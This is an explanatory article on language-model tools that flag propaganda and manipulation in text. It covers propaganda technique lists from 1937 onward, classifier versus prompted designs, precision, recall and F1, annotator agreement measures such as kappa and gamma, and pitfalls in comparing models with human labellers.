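# Reliability and capture risks of language models used to flag manipulation

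## What manipulation flaggers are and how they work

A manipulation flagger is a language model, or a system built on one, that marks text as manipulative. Most research on these tools covers news articles and social media posts, where they look for propaganda, bad arguments and emotional pressure.

A candidate for mayor might ask of an opponent, "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" The annotator instructions for *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) use this sentence to illustrate doubt, the technique of questioning the credibility of someone or something. A flagger using that paper's list of techniques could return four things: the span, or exact words at issue (here, the whole question); the label "doubt"; a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as 0.7; and an explanation, such as "The speaker hints that the opponent is unfit and gives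 no reason." (The score and explanation are invented for illustration.) *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a collection of labelled Arabic and English texts, divides the task into four questions: whether propaganda is present, which technique it uses, where it appears, and why the words support that verdict. Simpler tools only detect whether propaganda is present.

The label fits equally well whether the question is an unfair insinuation about a competent rival or a fair question about someone who has never run even a committee. So none of this shows whether the candidate did anything wrong.

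### Propaganda, techniques, fallacies, manipulation and falsehood

*Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) takes its definition of propaganda from a textbook by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, who describe it as a deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour to further the propagandist's aims. "Deliberate" and "systematic" describe the people and the campaign behind a text, and a single sentence rarely reveals either. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), which reports on an early competition for propaganda detectors, acknowledges that intent is not easy to prove and proposes searching the wording for specific techniques instead. Much of the field has done the same. This makes the task feasible for a machine, but the machine then detects techniques rather than intent.

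A persuasion technique is a named rhetorical device, such as loaded language or an appeal to fear, and honest people often use them. In *Prta*, Da San Martino, Shaar and colleagues (2020) ran their flagger on an excerpt from a speech Winston Churchill gave in May 1940. It found heavy use of propaganda techniques, including flag-waving and appeal to fear. The researchers thought this understandable, since Churchill was preparing the British for war. Fear was also a reasonable response to the facts. The flagger identified the techniques correctly, but its flags don't show whether Churchill misled anyone.

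Fallacies are narrower, because they need an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry starts from a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it really is. Rejecting someone's plan for the wetlands because she once hunted without a licence is a fallacy, but an insult on its own is not. Whether an appeal to a threat is fallacious also depends on context. A union's threat to strike gives an employer a real reason to act, whereas a threat of eviction is no evidence that a candidate is the best one for office.

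Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define, and philosophers still disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. The first could include graphic smoking warnings, which may work through emotion and add no new information, yet do not seem obviously manipulative. Trickery leaves out nagging, which is done openly, and pressure leaves out quiet deception. A workable compromise, close to one the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, defines manipulation as influence that works by misleading people or exploiting a weakness.

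Manipulation is also different from falsehood, so a manipulation flagger does a different job from a fact-checker. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Both statements report the same fact, but some evidence suggests that patients more often choose the operation when they hear the survival rate. A surgeon who picks that wording for its effect may be manipulating the patient with a true statement, though philosophers disagree about this case. Someone who passes on a wrong figure in good faith has said something false without manipulating anyone.

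### From seven devices to eighteen techniques

The lists that flaggers use descend from American classroom material of the 1930s. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, traces them to Clyde Miller, a journalist who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College. Miller published seven "propaganda devices" in November 1937 in the bulletin of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, a new body that taught the public to recognise propaganda. They reached a wider audience through the Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939), a study of the radio priest Charles Coughlin. The seven were:

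- name calling, or giving an idea a bad label;
- glittering generality, or attaching a "virtue word" such as democracy;
- transfer, or borrowing the prestige of something like a flag or a church;
- testimonial, or having a respected or hated person give a verdict;
- plain folks, or posing as an ordinary person;
- card stacking, or selecting facts and falsehoods to make the best or worst possible case;
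- band wagon, or claiming that everybody is already on board.

The Institute wrote that both good and bad propagandists use the devices, as does everyone else in daily life. Spotting a device was meant to start an inquiry in which people set the device aside and then judged the idea on its merits.

By one estimate, a million schoolchildren were soon using the method. Social scientists soon found that the categories overlapped, which made them a poor basis for counting. Other critics objected that the devices did not distinguish good propaganda from bad and made people suspicious of everything. This objection became serious once liberal opinion leaders wanted to rally the country against Hitler, because the Institute's method exposed self-serving language on the British side as well as the German.

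Da San Martino and colleagues found seven techniques in Miller's 1937 list, at least 24 in a later handbook of argument, and 69 on Wikipedia. For their own 2019 list, they chose eighteen that occurred in journalism and that an annotator could judge from the text alone. They kept Miller's name calling and bandwagon but dropped card stacking, because exposing it requires comparing the article with outside sources. This leaves a large gap, since an article that misleads by leaving things out may contain no phrase for a flagger to highlight.

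The list of techniques has kept changing since. Kmainasi and colleagues count 14 in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), another public competition, and 23 in its 2023 successor, whose list they use. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) labels Indian news with 20, including smears, which make up more than a fifth of everything its annotators marked. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical change by grouping messages by purpose, with labels such as "Shift Blame and Justify Aggression". Flaggers using these labels must again judge intent, which is difficult to prove. Two flaggers with different lists can disagree about a sentence even when both work correctly.

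### Two ways to build a flagger

One design is a fine-tuned classifier, a general language model trained further on labelled examples of the task. For the 2019 system, annotators marked 7,485 uses of a technique in 451 news articles. The researchers trained on 293 of the articles, used 57 to make design choices, and held back 101 for the final test. They started from BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a row of numbers reflecting its context, and added a layer with nineteen outputs per token, one for each technique and one for "no technique". During training, they repeatedly ran sentences through the model, compared its outputs with the annotators' labels, and adjusted its internal weights to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. The model then labels each token in a new article, and neighbouring tokens with the same label form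 a span.

The researchers also added a gate, a second output that assigns a weight to the sentence as a whole. This weight multiplies all the token outputs, so a weight near zero removes every flag in that sentence.

This system learns to identify doubt entirely from passages that annotators marked as doubt, without a written definition. The corpus has 562 such passages but fifteen for straw man (refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view), which is very little to learn from.

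The other design gives a general model such as GPT-5 a prompt containing the list of techniques, their definitions, the required answer format and the text to check. The prompt may also include a few worked examples or a request to reason before answering. The model answers in ordinary text, and a small program reads the answer and finds the quoted words in the original. In one of the formats Kmainasi and colleagues tested, the model also gives an occurrence number for each quotation, because the same phrase can appear twice and only one use may deserve the flag.

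Such a model can easily produce explanations, but some are better evidence of how it decided than others. Afroz and colleagues distinguish an explanation written after the decision, which cannot have guided it, from reasoning that the model writes first and then uses to pick out spans of text. They argue that only the second kind deserves trust. Writing the reasoning first makes it part of the input to the answer, but does not prove that the model relied on it.

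The two designs can also be combined. Kmainasi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, to write out labels, spans and explanations. In practice, the definition is still easier to change in a prompted flagger, which needs an edit to a paragraph, than in a fine-tuned one, which usually needs new labels and another round of training.

Both designs have a threshold, the score above which the system shows a flag. Prta lets users adjust it with a slider. When the researchers set it to 0.4 for the Churchill speech, some of the techniques the system had detected were no longer highlighted. A prompted model may give no score, in which case the wording of the prompt sets the threshold. For example, "flag only clear cases" sets a higher bar than "flag anything suspicious". A score of 0.7 can't be assumed to mean that seven in ten such flags are right unless someone has checked.

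### Counting right and wrong flags

To test a flagger, researchers compare its output with reference labels, the human judgements that serve as the answer key. (Annotators often disagree among themselves, and researchers track this with agreement coefficients, which correct for chance.) Suppose a flagger processes 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are manipulative according to the reference labels:

| | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Total |
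|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are manipulative (80 of 170, or 47%). Recall is the share of manipulative items that the system flagged (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of non-manipulative items that it flagged (90 of 900, or 10%). The base rate is the share of all items that are manipulative (100 of 1,000, or 10%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.59 here. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low when either precision or recall is low.

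With a higher threshold, the flagger might catch only 50 of the manipulative sentences but wrongly flag only 20 of the others. Precision then rises to 71%, recall drops to 50%, and F1 is still 0.59. F1 doesn't reflect the difference between 90 false alarms and 20, though a reader would find these two very different tools.

The base rate matters just as much. If the flagger keeps its original recall of 80% and false positive rate of 10%, but only 10 sentences in 1,000 are manipulative, it makes 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, so precision falls to about 7%. Test collections often contain far more propaganda than this. In ProBel, 28% of the English items and 63.7% of the Arabic ones are positive. In the 2019 test, flagging every sentence gave a recall of 100%, a precision of 23.9% and an F1 of 0.39, which is the baseline for judging the best trained model's F1 of 0.61.

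Scoring spans requires a further rule, because a flag may cover only some of the right words. Da San Martino and colleagues give partial credit by counting characters. If the reference span is "Is he ready to be the Mayor?" (28 characters) and the flagger marks "ready to be the Mayor" (21), the flag earns full credit for precision and 21/28, or 0.75, for recall. A flag with the wrong label earns nothing. A flagger's accuracy can only be stated for a particular task. Under this rule, their system's best F1 was 0.39 for finding spans and 0.23 for finding spans and naming the technique.

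Kmainasi and colleagues compared the two designs by asking models whether English texts contained any propaganda technique. They scored the models by macro-F1, here the average of the F1 scores for texts with and without propaganda. GPT-5, prompted with definitions, scored 0.657 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.673, while the much smaller fine-tuned Qwen model scored 0.735. The gap was wider in Arabic, where GPT-5 scored 0.646, Gemini 0.505 and Qwen 0.763. Some of Qwen's advantage may come from better judgement, but some probably comes from familiarity with one team of annotators' habits, which would not carry over to another team's labels.

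Stähelin and colleagues offer a more concrete reason why models make mistakes without fine-tuning. In tweets about the war in Ukraine, their four models tended to flag neutral reporting if it contained words such as "Nazi" or "genocide". Fine-tuning on just 210 tweets sharply reduced this error. All four models were fairly small, so the largest ones may be less prone to it.

Better reasoning can bring a prompted model closer to a fine-tuned one, though not consistently. Afroz and colleagues repeatedly rewrote a model's reasoning and kept only the versions that improved the spans it marked. On Indian news, this method reached an F1 of 0.364, compared with 0.285 when the model was simply asked to reason and 0.412 when it was fine-tuned. On an English news collection, the method's best F1 was 0.200, no better than a prompt with one worked example.

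### What people use flaggers for

Reading aids highlight passages for readers or writers. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes one that would also fetch the works an article cites and check whether the article represents them fairly, which would begin to close the card-stacking gap. Platform moderators can use flags to choose which posts to examine before they spread. Researchers use flaggers to code more text than people could read. For example, Prta's builders compared gun-control coverage and found loaded language at both the BBC and Fox News, with more flag-waving and slogans at Fox. Developers and outside testers can also run a flagger on a chatbot's replies to check whether the chatbot manipulates its users.

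Mistakes are much more serious in some of these uses than in others. A person whose post is wrongly removed from a platform can't ignore the error the way a reader can ignore a bad highlight.

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a flagger needs to consider both how reliable it is and whose definition of manipulation it enforces. Its flags are reliable if they match careful human judgement and stay the same when only the speaker or the wording changes. But a flagger could perfectly match reference labels that classify one party's slogans as manipulation and the other's as plain speech. In the extreme case, called definition capture, a government or faction could take over the definition to serve itself.

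The second question is as old as the lists. In *Glittering Generalities*, Bauer (2024) argues from the Institute's letters that its neutral-sounding definition of propaganda carried progressive politics. Its funder, the department-store owner Edward Filene, vocally supported President Roosevelt's New Deal. In June 1937 he warned Miller that he might stop funding the project if it became mainly "scientific" and not real propaganda against pressure groups. Filene died that September, and the Institute later criticized British as well as German propaganda, which suggests that it did not simply serve his aims. Filene's opponents also used the word "propaganda" against him. In 1937 the conservative magazine *American Mercury* ran a three-part exposé of propaganda by the Roosevelt administration and named Filene as one of the propagandists.

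## Defining manipulation and labelling examples

Before people can label the examples used to check a flagger's answers, they need to decide what counts as manipulation. For example, an annotator might see this invented post: "Three people in our town died the week after their vaccination. Is anyone looking into it?" The annotator could judge it by the technique it uses, its author's intent, or its effect on readers. These approaches can lead to different labels, and each requires different information.

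### Technique, intent and effect

Technique is the easiest to check. The post questions whether someone is doing their job, so it fits doubt, and arguably appeal to fear as well. In principle, the annotator needs only the text and a list of definitions, but some techniques also require judging facts or intentions. The list by Da San Martino and colleagues includes "intentional vagueness", and nobody can tell from a vague sentence alone whether its author meant to be vague. It also includes causal oversimplification, which they illustrate with the claim that the Second World War would never have happened if France had not declared war on Germany. An annotator who knew nothing about the 1930s would have little reason to mark that claim.

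Definitions by intent depend on what the author was trying to do. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. For example, a belief should fit the evidence, and fear should fit the danger. Manipulative action is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, explains that the ideals are the ones the manipulator accepts. So the person who wrote the post is manipulating his neighbours by frightening them if he knows that all three people died in a car crash, but not if he sincerely thinks the vaccine killed them, even if he is wrong. To label the post, an annotator would have to know what its writer believed, which can't be determined from two sentences.

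Klenk calls this the most influential account of manipulation and credits it with handling many standard cases, though he goes on to reject it. Anne Barnhill proposed a rival in 2014 that focuses on the target instead. She defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals, in ways that typically don't serve their interests. As worded, this depends on whether readers end up misinformed or too frightened, and whether that is bad for them, not on what the poster believes. The annotator would need to know how many vaccinated people die in an ordinary week by coincidence, and how readers reacted, since one may have shrugged and another cancelled an appointment.

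Another account defines manipulation as hidden influence. In its best-known version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Applying this definition again requires knowledge of the audience, and it doesn't easily cover guilt trips, which people usually notice. The encyclopedia also points out that making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral. Two annotators could therefore apply the same definition to the same message and still disagree, because they disagree about the plan. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter that reviews existing attempts to define manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition can capture it.

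Dataset builders need a definition before philosophers agree on one, and they often combine the approaches. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, describe mental manipulation as a deceptive tactic for influencing thoughts and emotions for personal gain. They cite Barnhill for this, although her definition requires neither deception nor gain for the manipulator. They asked five students whether each of 220 dialogues from the television contest *Survivor* contained manipulation and, if so, which of eleven techniques appeared. The students found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but struggled with denial and feigned innocence. That makes sense, because feigned innocence looks just like real innocence to anyone who doesn't know what happened.

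### Agreement beyond chance

If annotators can't agree on what to mark, a model can't learn it reliably from them either, so researchers usually have several people label the same texts. The obvious measure is the share of texts on which they agree, but this can be very misleading. Suppose that two people, A and B, label 100 sentences:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
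| A does not flag | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 sentences out of 100. But 85 of these are sentences in which neither saw anything, and two people who each flagged ten sentences at random would agree on most of those too. The chance that both would flag a given sentence is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01. The chance that neither would is 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. Random flagging would therefore produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement gets from there towards 100%:

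kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A and B flagged 15 different sentences between them, but both flagged only 5 of these, which is consistent with the low kappa.

Kappa also depends on the base rate. If both had flagged 45 sentences, neither had flagged another 45, and each had flagged 5 alone, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. A kappa from a collection in which half the items are propaganda can't be compared directly with one from ordinary news.

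*Exposing propaganda* (2024) shows how agreement scores can mislead when they aren't corrected for chance. Six annotators applied labels such as "propaganda", "exaggeration" and "fake news" to articles from regular and alternative outlets. On a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, they agreed more about the regular press on every label. But they rarely applied most of the labels to the regular press, and never applied two of them, so much of their agreement was that a label did not apply.

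Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels, and compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. For A and B, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as their kappa. The five students who labelled *Survivor* reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43, which Khanna and colleagues describe as moderate.

Agreement can be higher when people judge a whole post. In *Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024), ten annotators labelled 12,000 posts for bias and propaganda, with two people labelling each of 1,200 posts as a check. Their kappa for propaganda averaged 0.70, and agreement was higher when the researchers reduced the labels to yes or no.

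Spans are harder to compare because annotators choose where each one starts and ends. Comparing them word by word gives credit for partial overlaps, but a disagreement over one long passage then counts as much as a dozen over short insults. A word can also have several labels, since a sentence that expresses doubt may contain name calling.

Gamma, which Yann Mathet and colleagues published in 2015, deals with this in two steps. It first pairs the two annotators' spans to minimize the total mismatch, which counts differences in position and label plus a penalty for each unpaired span. It then compares that mismatch with the average for randomly placed annotations. If the real mismatch is 40% of the random average, gamma is 0.6. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Da San Martino and colleagues chose gamma because it covers both finding and labelling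 spans and allows spans to overlap, though they note that it is pessimistic.

### What trained annotators agree on

Da San Martino and colleagues built the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, a collection of 451 news articles, for their 2019 classifier. They took the articles from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, labelled as propagandistic and 36 that it did not. The ratings determined where the examples came from, but not which sentences counted as propaganda. The 13 outlets supplied 372 of the articles (82.5%), and Freedom Outpost alone supplied 133. Most of the 13 are on the American right, so a classifier trained on the corpus learns what flag-waving or name calling looks like mainly from right-wing outlets.

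The team considered paying members of the public to do the labelling, but preliminary experiments showed that the average annotator was unlikely to recognise even clear propaganda when it matched their own beliefs. The team instead hired a professional annotation company, which provided four annotators and two "consolidators".

In a trial on six articles, the four annotators reached a gamma agreement of only 0.34 for finding spans. The researchers therefore split the work into two stages and divided the articles between two teams of three. In each team, two annotators first marked an article independently, then met a consolidator to discuss every span and agree on a final version. The work took 395 hours, or more than 50 minutes per article.

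In the first stage, the two pairs of annotators reached a gamma of 0.30 and 0.34 for spans alone, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. Requiring the same technique lowered agreement only slightly, so the annotators mostly disagreed about whether to mark something at all. After consolidation, agreement between each annotator and the final version ranged from 0.42 to 0.76. Each annotator helped write that final version, so these scores measure how much of their original labelling was kept and are weak evidence of whether a new team would reach the same result. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* reports an average gamma of 0.6 for its version of the corpus, and that figure also compares annotators with the final labels.

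Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, took a different approach to disagreement. Their dataset, FAINA, contains 1,440 Italian Twitter posts about migration, climate change and public health. They took ten of the posts with the most likes and retweets for each topic in each month from 2019 to 2022. Two experts, both native speakers trained in linguistics, marked every fallacy they found, using a list of 20 types.

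The annotators worked in five rounds, starting with 60 posts and ending with 720. In each round, they labelled alone, discussed the spans they disagreed on, and corrected only errors and lapses of attention. Where both readings seemed reasonable, they kept both. This took about 380 hours, or 16 minutes of work per post, and produced 11,064 spans. The final gamma was 0.62 for finding spans and 0.54 for classifying them. These figures were measured after discussion, so they can't be compared with the 0.30 and 0.34 from the first stage of the propaganda corpus.

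Agreement varied greatly between fallacies, from 0.34 for cherry picking to 0.71 for doubt. Doubt often has visible signs, and the FAINA guidelines list some, including question marks, "maybe" and "are we sure that...?". Cherry picking means selecting evidence that supports a position and ignoring the rest. The guidelines' example is someone who argues that the river Dora is full of water, so global warming isn't real. Most annotators would know what evidence that leaves out, but if a post cites one real study about a medicine, they may not know what the other studies found.

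The same problem led Da San Martino and colleagues to drop card stacking from their list. Ramponi and colleagues kept a close relative, cherry picking, and annotators agreed on it least of the 20 categories. Span length doesn't seem to be the reason. Straw man spans were the longest, averaging 36 tokens against 29 for cherry picking, but had an agreement score (gamma) of 0.56. Loaded language spans averaged under three tokens and reached only 0.44. The score for cherry picking is less certain than most, though, because it is based on just 94 spans.

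Under the guidelines, annotators should judge only whether an argument is valid and ignore whether a statement is true, but they can't always do this. For instance, a slippery slope is a claim that an action will have an exaggerated consequence, but the guidelines exempt cases where evidence makes that consequence plausible. Annotators have to know the evidence to apply this exemption.

### How the list of labels changes agreement

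If doubt is easier to agree on because its signs are in the text, labels for intent should be harder to agree on than labels for technique. Stähelin and colleagues compared the two on their dataset of tweets about the war in Ukraine. Kappa was 0.31 for their intent-focused labels and 0.59 for an existing list of techniques. They attribute the gap to several intents often being plausible at once.

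But the comparison may not be a fair one. The technique labels come from Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, who ran two labelling studies with three annotators each. In the first, the annotators worked unaided. In the second, they saw spans and technique labels suggested by a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, before choosing one overall technique for the tweet. Krippendorff's alpha rose enormously:

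| | Individual techniques | Three broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| With a model's suggestions | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The aided figure for individual techniques is 0.594, the same as the figure Stähelin and colleagues give for the technique list, so it is probably the same measurement. They describe no such help for people applying the intent labels. If the measurement is the same, the 0.31 for intent comes from people working alone, while the 0.59 for techniques comes from people who had all seen the same hints. The unaided annotators in Sahitaj and colleagues agreed less on techniques than Stähelin's did on intent, though the tweets and annotators were different. Intent may still be harder to agree on, but these numbers don't establish it.

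The jump in agreement from 0.12 to 0.59 is also hard to interpret. The suggestions may have helped people notice things they would have missed, or they may have led three people to copy the same source, which would raise agreement even if the source were wrong. The annotators' majority choice matched the model's overall label, which they hadn't seen, with a kappa of 0.84. That figure fits both explanations, and it is slightly inflated because the researchers used a random model prediction wherever the annotators had no majority. The second study also used a different sample of tweets and replaced the most experienced annotator. Sahitaj and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too heavily on a model's suggestions. Giving different suggestions to different people would show how much of the agreement came from copying.

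The suggestions cut the average time per tweet from 152 seconds to 41, although practice may explain some of the drop.

Merging categories also raises agreement. In Sahitaj's grouping, loaded language and name calling both count as emotional appeals, so if one annotator chooses the first and another the second, they still agree on the category. Stähelin and colleagues grouped the techniques using a formula that accounted for how often they appeared on the same tweets. With six groups, including one for no propaganda, kappa was 0.72. Four annotators then relabelled tweets using the six groups and reached an alpha of 0.78, but they too could see the earlier, more detailed labels.

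A merged category also gives the reader less information. A reader can check a sentence for "name calling", whereas "emotional and loaded persuasion" could describe most political speech. And merging doesn't improve agreement much when annotators disagree widely to begin with. Without a model's suggestions, merging individual techniques into three categories raised alpha only from 0.12 to 0.21.

### Mistakes and defensible differences

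Two common explanations for disagreement between annotators are that somebody made a mistake and that the text supports more than one answer. If mistakes cause the disagreement, an annotator who sees a colleague's label should usually accept or refute it, and discussion should bring the two close to full agreement, whereas if several answers are defensible, some disagreement should remain however long they talk.

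The propaganda corpus offers good evidence of annotator mistakes. In the first stage, annotators marked 11,122 spans that their partner did not. After discussion, the teams kept 5,921, or 53%. Da San Martino and colleagues conclude that disagreements generally arose because one annotator had missed something. If each kept span became one final label, nearly 80% of the 7,485 labels in the corpus mark text that one of two trained professionals initially left unmarked.

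However, the teams discarded the other 47%, and the share they kept ranged from 31% for one annotator to 70% for another. This variation could reflect differences in skill or in how well each annotator argued. The procedure required a single final version, so it could not record cases where both people had reasonable views.

FAINA's procedure did, which makes it a better test. Over the five rounds, the annotators' labels before discussion moved closer to their labels after it, as you'd expect if practice reduces mistakes. But their agreement on spans after discussion, measured by gamma, stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 in every round. The annotators also became harder to persuade in the later rounds. Ramponi and colleagues suggest that they had come to understand the fallacies better, though after hundreds of hours of argument the two may also have become more stubborn. The split between errors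 and real differences depends on the annotators' own judgement. Even so, it is hard to explain by carelessness alone why agreement stayed in that range.

The labelling format can also create disagreement. The unaided annotators in Sahitaj and colleagues had to choose the single most important technique in each tweet, and on 52% of tweets all three chose different ones. The language model later searched the propaganda tweets, and in over 90% of those where it found any suspect spans, it found at least two. Two people who choose different techniques for the same tweet may both be right about what it contains.

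*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) studied a related task: identifying the human values people see behind an argument, rather than whether it manipulates anyone. One argument for a multi-party political system was that it would bring fresh ideas. One annotator linked this to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security. The researchers trained models to predict from the text alone whether annotators would disagree, and the best did far better than chance. This suggests that the disagreement wasn't just random slips, which the text couldn't predict. But some texts may be confusing in ways that reliably cause mistakes, so the result doesn't prove that every answer was defensible.

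The members of the public who missed propaganda they agreed with were not careless, but their labels weren't a reasonable alternative reading either. Keeping every annotator's answer would preserve this partisan bias along with the legitimate differences. Settling on one answer would hide the bias if the people choosing it shared the same politics.

What counts as a mistake also depends on the definition of propaganda. Sahitaj's tweets came from an earlier dataset whose annotators had marked 4,534 of them as propaganda. The language model found no propaganda in 94 of these. When the researchers checked the 94 by hand, they found clear propaganda in 30, while the other 64 were news reports, discussions or opinion pieces with no explicit propaganda. Those 64 labels would be errors if propaganda had to be explicit, but the original guidelines defined it as deliberate expressions aimed at influencing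 opinions, and an opinion piece fits that definition.

Mistakes seem to explain much of the disagreement before discussion, especially over whether to mark something at all, but less of the disagreement that remains afterwards. Careful and fair-minded people would probably still disagree sometimes about labels that depend on an author's intent or on evidence outside the text.

### What the highest possible score means

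If annotators disagree because of mistakes, a single reference label makes sense. Researchers should find and correct the errors, and a perfect model would then score 1.0. Such a model could also outperform individual annotators, since it wouldn't make errors from fatigue or skipped lines.

When an example has several defensible labels, accepting only one means counting the others as errors. Stähelin and colleagues give the example of a sarcastic tweet that accuses someone of excusing Nazis because the Nazis are killing Russians. Of seven raters, three thought the tweet was meant to delegitimise an opponent, two thought it shifted blame, and two thought it distorted reality. The reference label became "delegitimise". A model that answers "shift blame" gets no credit, although two raters chose that label. Even the reference label matches the judgement of only 43% of the raters.

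In the earlier example of 100 sentences, scoring B's flags against A's gives precision and recall of 5 out of 10, so F1 is 0.50 even though both people are competent. A flagger that scored 0.90 against A would have learned A's labelling habits, including the ones B rejects.

Ramponi and colleagues keep both experts' labels as separate answer keys and average a model's scores against the two. This treats the experts equally, but it lowers the highest score available to a model that gives a single answer. In the 100-sentence example, a model that copied A exactly would score 1.0 against A and 0.50 against B, for an average of 0.75. The best possible average is 0.80, which a model gets by flagging all 15 sentences that either person flagged, so in this case the scoring rewards including sentences that only one person flagged.

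The highest possible score can also differ between models in the same test. In the FAINA experiments, the fine-tuned models produced a separate set of labels for each expert, and the researchers scored each set against the expert it imitated, so these models could in theory reach 1.0. The prompted models could not, because they gave one answer, which the researchers scored against both experts. This difference probably explains only a little of the fine-tuned models' wide lead, but it means the two sets of scores aren't on quite the same scale.

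Agreement coefficients don't set an upper limit on model scores either. A gamma of 0.62 doesn't limit models to an F1 of 0.62, because gamma and F1 measure different things. The most useful comparison is between the model and a person who didn't help write the reference labels, with both scored on the same texts by the same rule.

An answer key can also record how many people chose each label. The sarcastic tweet would then count as three-sevenths "delegitimise", and a model would score well by predicting that split. This takes more annotators than most projects can afford. With two experts, FAINA can show that a label is disputed, but not what share of readers would object to it.

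## Comparing a model's flags with those of people and other models

Suppose a newspaper has labelled 500 articles for manipulative techniques and wants to know whether a language model could label the rest. To make a fair comparison, the newspaper first sets aside some labelled articles that nobody uses while building the tool. It measures how well its annotators agree on those articles, then scores the model on them using the same measure. It runs the model again to see whether the answers change. Finally, it compares the model with others on the same articles.

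### Held-out text and repeated runs

The competition behind *SemEval-2020 Task 11* shows why the held-out articles matter. Teams could submit answers for 75 development articles as often as they liked and see their scores. They then had a few days to label 90 new articles with no feedback. At finding propaganda spans, the team in first place on the development articles fell to 25th on the new ones, and its F1 dropped from 0.53 to 0.36. The second-place team fell to 18th. The organisers suspect overfitting, which happens when a system learns the quirks of particular texts instead of the task.

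Prompts can overfit too, if someone tries many on the test articles and reports the best. Jose and Greenstadt tried up to six versions of each kind of prompt and reported the highest-scoring one, which probably inflates the models' scores a little.

Agreement between people shows what a good score for the model would be, so it comes before the model's score. If two trained annotators agree with a kappa of 0.45, a model that agrees with each of them at 0.45 is doing about as well as a person. The same kappa would be poor if the annotators agreed at 0.80.

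Repeating a run shows how much a model's score varies by chance. Jurkiewicz, Borchmann and colleagues (2020), in *ApplicaAI at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, trained the same span-finding model ten times and changed only the random seed, a number that affects things like the order of the training examples. One version averaged an F1 of 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and its best run reached 0.52. A team that trained it once could easily have reported anything from 0.46 to 0.52. The same researchers won the competition's other task, naming the technique in a given passage, by 62.07% to 62.01%. In their tests on that task, a single model's score typically varied by about 1.5 percentage points depending on which sixth of the data they held out, so a lead of 0.06 points is almost no evidence that the winning system was better.

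A prompted model's answers can vary even without a training run, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Its average score can stay the same while many of its labels change. Suppose a model labels 100 sentences twice, as manipulative or not, and gets 80 right each time. If its mistakes fall on random sentences in each run, the two runs will disagree on about 32 of them. A good test therefore reports how many labels changed as well as how much the score changed.

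### GPT-4 against a baseline that had the answers half filled in

In 2024, Jose and Greenstadt published results that seemed to show prompted models doing much worse than a fine-tuned one at finding propaganda techniques. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to find six techniques in articles from the Propaganda Techniques Corpus. GPT-4 did best of the three, with an average F1 of 0.16. A baseline fine-tuned from RoBERTa, a BERT-like model, scored 0.67.

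But the two systems did different tasks. GPT-4 had to search an article and return every phrase that used a given technique. The baseline was the winning system of Jurkiewicz and colleagues, and its 0.67 comes from a task in which the organisers supplied the propaganda passage and asked only for the technique's name. The scores show this, because the baseline figures that Jose and Greenstadt report for all six techniques match Jurkiewicz and colleagues' development results on that task, including 0.80 for loaded language, 0.74 for name calling and 0.82 for flag-waving.

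Giving a system the passage to label makes a large difference. When Jurkiewicz and colleagues gave their system the passage, it identified doubt with an F1 of 0.63. When the system had to find passages itself, it missed 51% of those marked as doubt, found part of another 42%, and found only 6% in full. Its F1 for finding passages of any kind was 0.52 on the same articles, even though it didn't have to name the technique.

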